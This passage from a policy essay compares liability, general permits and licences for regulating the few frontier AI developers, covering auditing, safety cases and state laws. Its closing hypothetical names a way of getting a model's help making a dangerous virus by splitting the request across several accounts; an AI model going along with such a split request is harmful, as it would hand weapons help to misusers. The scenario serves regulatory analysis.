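Shavell illustrates this with firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator acts alone, it should make every firm spend about $86 on precautions.

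| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Best standard when liability also applies | Does liability improve on regulation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Yes |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Yes |
| $60,000 | 50% | About $86 | No |

In the last row, no firm fears lawsuits enough to do more than the standard requires. The best standard also rises if the regulator knows of a danger that firms underestimate, from $70 to $81 in one version of the first row.

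Granting immunity to every firm that meets the standard would leave safety to regulation alone. In the last row, this would not reduce safety, but victims would lose their compensation. In the first row, the most dangerous firms would no longer take extra care. These firms would also gain the most from immunity, because they expect the most lawsuits and have the most to lose. A voluntary scheme offering immunity would therefore tend to attract the firms for which lawsuits do the most good.

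The model assumes that the regulator can set and enforce a standard of care. The American frontier laws mostly concern disclosure, so the standard of care they set, in Shavell's sense, is low. Until that standard rises, even weak liability may provide much of the legal incentive to take care, and a developer that received immunity for following these laws would have little legal reason to do more than they require.

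## A regulated class of a few firms

Agencies usually write general permits because they have too many applicants to examine individually. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, uses them for seawalls and other small projects. Frontier AI has so few developers that a general permit might not save any work.

### How many developers the thresholds cover

There seems to be no official count of frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026, counts roughly five. Six companies signed the White House Accord, but one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Five is a reasonable working figure for the United States, and ten is a cautious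 upper limit. Foreign developers could add a few more, because New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based.

New York should soon have a list of large frontier developers, but not smaller ones. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal the state has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

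The number of regulated firms also depends on how the law measures training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that failed halfway. They also point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at maths and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

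### When a general permit saves money

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency spends $20 million writing a general permit and $0.1 million processing each notice under it. Reviewing a release individually costs $2 million. If *N* is the number of decisions, the general permit is cheaper when

20 + 0.1*N* < 2*N*,

which is true when *N* is above 10.5. The agency therefore needs at least 11 decisions to justify writing the permit.

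| Firms and releases | Decisions | Individual review | General permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, one release each | 5 | $10 million | $20.5 million |
| Ten firms, one release each | 10 | $20 million | $21 million |
| One firm, eleven releases | 11 | $22 million | $21.1 million |
| Five firms, six releases each | 30 | $60 million | $23 million |

A small class of firms does not by itself rule out a general permit, because the case for one depends on how many decisions have to be made. Even a single developer could justify a general permit if its work required enough of them.

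But the agency only gets these savings if the permit stays useful for long enough. Suppose the 30 releases happen over five years, and AI changes so fast that the agency has to rewrite the permit every year. It would then spend $100 million on writing and $3 million on notices, compared with $60 million for individual reviews. With yearly rewrites, the agency would need at least 11 releases a year to break even.

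The number of decisions also depends on what counts as a new release. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's own framework defines when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report (Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). A licensing law that borrowed this approach could let a developer avoid reviews by setting a high threshold for what counts as a new release. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, so a law that counted every change could require hundreds of reviews a year.

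Administrative savings are a fairly weak reason to prefer a general permit for frontier AI. In the last row of the table, individual review costs $37 million more than a general permit. It would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of a $500 billion disaster across all 30 releases by more than one in 13,500. Delay could matter more than officials' time. If each review also cost the public $10 million by holding back a useful model, individual review would need to reduce that chance by about one in 1,500 to be worthwhile.

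### Rules that fit one firm, and officials who need its help

Biber and Ruhl argue that an agency writing a general permit can't easily single out one firm. This argument is much weaker when the agency regulates only five firms. An agency that required developers to monitor all their users would know which companies already did so, and which one couldn't because it published its models' weights.

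Officials might unintentionally favour one firm, because the easiest rule to write describes what some developer already does. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Developers would also supply the measurements. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but would have it publish its methods, get others to validate them and keep the final say.

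A regulator also needs staff who understand frontier models, but it will struggle to find experts with no ties to the firms it supervises, because most have worked for the companies that build the models. Khan thinks some movement between the regulator and these companies is close to unavoidable and recommends cooling-off periods and rules on conflicts of interest. People who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, have since moved into both government and industry. One contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that their advice was biased.

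Private auditors are in a harder position, because they need the companies' money as well as their knowledge. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with a hundred, which adds to the temptation to compete on leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. These evaluators rely on developers for access to future models, so they may soften their criticism even if a charity pays their wages. The paper suggests that insurers, a public fund or an industry levy could pay auditors instead, but says there is too little evidence to choose between them. A levy would end auditors' financial dependence on individual developers, but a developer could still shut out an evaluator it disliked unless evaluators had a legal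 right of access.

Khan questions whether a class this small needs private auditors. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for officials to do. With about five developers, a government team might start sooner and be more independent, though it would need enough staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so review would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan would prefer a short extension.

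### Threats and barriers

A regulator may hesitate to suspend a company that much of the economy depends on. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a frontier system that serves hundreds of millions of people and organisations and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. Shutting it down could harm more people than the violation did, and the developer would know that.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows that officials will sometimes take that risk, though they lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. Threatening to block a developer's next model while leaving its existing ones running would do less damage, so developers would be more likely to believe the threat. Fines are currently a poor substitute. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en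 72 horas* (2026). The higher figure is only 0.6% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

The rules for a small class can also keep it small. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with revenues of $500 million and 0.05% at one with revenues of $20 billion. A general permit helps newcomers somewhat, because they can read the conditions and estimate the cost before they raise money. It helps much less if the conditions describe the methods of the five established companies and the newcomer uses a different method.

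### What is easier with a few firms

The main advantage of a small class is that officials can supervise it closely. In New York, large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Five developers would produce 20 summaries a year, and a small team could read and ask questions about every one. Khan reports that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. If CAISI spent it all on supervising five developers, it could spend $20 million a year on each.

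With only a few firms to oversee, a regulator could also examine a safety case for each important release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, someone independent reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the regulator or the company's board uses it. A company's safety framework covers all its models, but a safety case covers one system, and in it the developer has to explain why following the framework makes that system safe enough.

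In their sketch of a safety case, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the model cannot do certain dangerous things, citing test results and reports from outsiders who tried to misuse it. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and must write a new case once the model improves beyond that.

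Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and critics say they can give false assurance. The figure of one in ten million also looks far more precise than current knowledge of language models can support. Regulating only a few firms makes reviews feasible but does not fill that gap in knowledge.

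Finally, a frontier developer would find it hard to go unnoticed, because spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model attracts attention. A scrapyard, by contrast, can skip its stormwater notice without anyone finding out. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think that would be obvious in such a small industry, and courts already know how to treat related companies as one. The state laws also count affiliates' revenue. Officials would find it harder to notice a *model* that a known developer used only internally.

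### Rules for companies and rules for models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which developers to regulate based on the company instead of its models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or planned to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks instead of drug makers, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, while a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

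Some dangers do not come from any one model. A thief might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control. A capable AI agent that knows nothing about viruses could work with a weaker model that knows about them. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

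Company-based rules would also avoid some arguments over what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. Part of the difficulty would remain, because someone would have to decide which decisions count as "major". But the regulator's workload would be predictable, because reviewing five companies once a year means 25 reviews in five years, however many models they release.

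Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. Their rules would still be useful for the largest developers, but a cheap model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need separate rules.

Most current laws and proposals combine rules based on models with rules based on companies. California and New York, for example, use both to set their thresholds and duties. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also has both kinds of threshold. According to Baker Botts, it would apply to a developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Combining the two makes sense because a company's security and management are the same from one release to the next. A regulator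 can therefore check them once for the whole company and review individual models only when they are much more capable than the last.

### Principles and detailed rules

A regulator must also decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules that prescribe a particular test. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know what developers should do, but they cost more to enforce and leave developers unsure whether they have complied.

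Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and building up expertise quickly. Regulation should then probably become more detailed over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are changing quickly and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
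- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The last two are more plausible in a small class of rich companies. Officials can discuss a vague principle with each of five developers, and all five can afford lawyers. But the officials and developers may settle its meaning in private, where newcomers and the public cannot object. Publishing the regulator's decisions and reasons would reduce this danger.

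The choice between principles and detailed rules also limits what legal protection a regulator can sensibly offer. Immunity on the condition of being "safe and secure" would be worth little to a developer, because proving it had met the condition would mean arguing the whole question of safety. Immunity therefore needs detailed conditions, which regulators are least able to write while the methods are new. Leniency works better than immunity under principles, because an official can judge good faith without a precise rule.

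The American states began without detailed rules or close oversight. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California may now be moving beyond transparency. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are only proposals, but they go roughly in the direction that Schuett and colleagues recommended.

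### One release under three schemes

Suppose a developer releases a new model in March. In June, an outside researcher finds that users can get the model to help them make a dangerous virus by splitting the request among several accounts. Nobody has been hurt yet. The table shows who would act under simplified versions of the three schemes.

| Step | Good-faith plan | General permit | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
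| Setting the safety conditions | The developer | The agency, for all developers at once | The agency, for this model |
| Testing before release | The developer, perhaps with an auditor it hires | The developer, which certifies the results | The developer, then the agency's reviewers |
| Deciding on release | The developer | The developer, unless an official objects within 30 days | The agency |
| Reporting the weakness in June | The developer, if it keeps its promises | The developer, as a condition of the permit | The developer, as a condition of the licence |
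| Responding to it | The developer decides whether to restrict the model | The agency can suspend the model's coverage, or add a condition for all developers | The agency can suspend the licence until the developer revises its safety case |
| If the developer hides it | An official may withdraw leniency | It loses its protection for that breach | It may lose the licence |

The White House Accord is the closest current example of a good-faith plan. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that the six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under a plan like this, a conscientious developer might fix the weakness within hours, but a careless one could leave the model running, and officials might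 not find out until someone exploited the weakness.

State reporting laws would apply under any of the schemes, but they might not help in June, because a weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as a critical safety incident. If someone exploited it and caused serious harm, the developer would have 72 hours to tell New York and generally 15 days to tell California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that New York's attorney general could also ask a court for an order against a developer that broke the law.

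The general permit has an advantage if other developers' models share the weakness, because the agency can require all five to check for it at once. This works only if the permit allows urgent changes without months of public comment. But if the original conditions did not mention requests split among accounts, a developer that met them would keep its protection for March to June, even if a careful competitor would have tested for the problem.

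Under a licence, the agency's reviewers might have caught the weakness in March, if they had thought to test several accounts together. If they had missed it, the safety case would rest on an assumption that had turned out to be false. The agency could then suspend the licence, or let the model stay in use with new safeguards while the developer revised its case. It would have to contact the other four developers separately, which would take an official a morning but could take months if there were thousands of licence holders.
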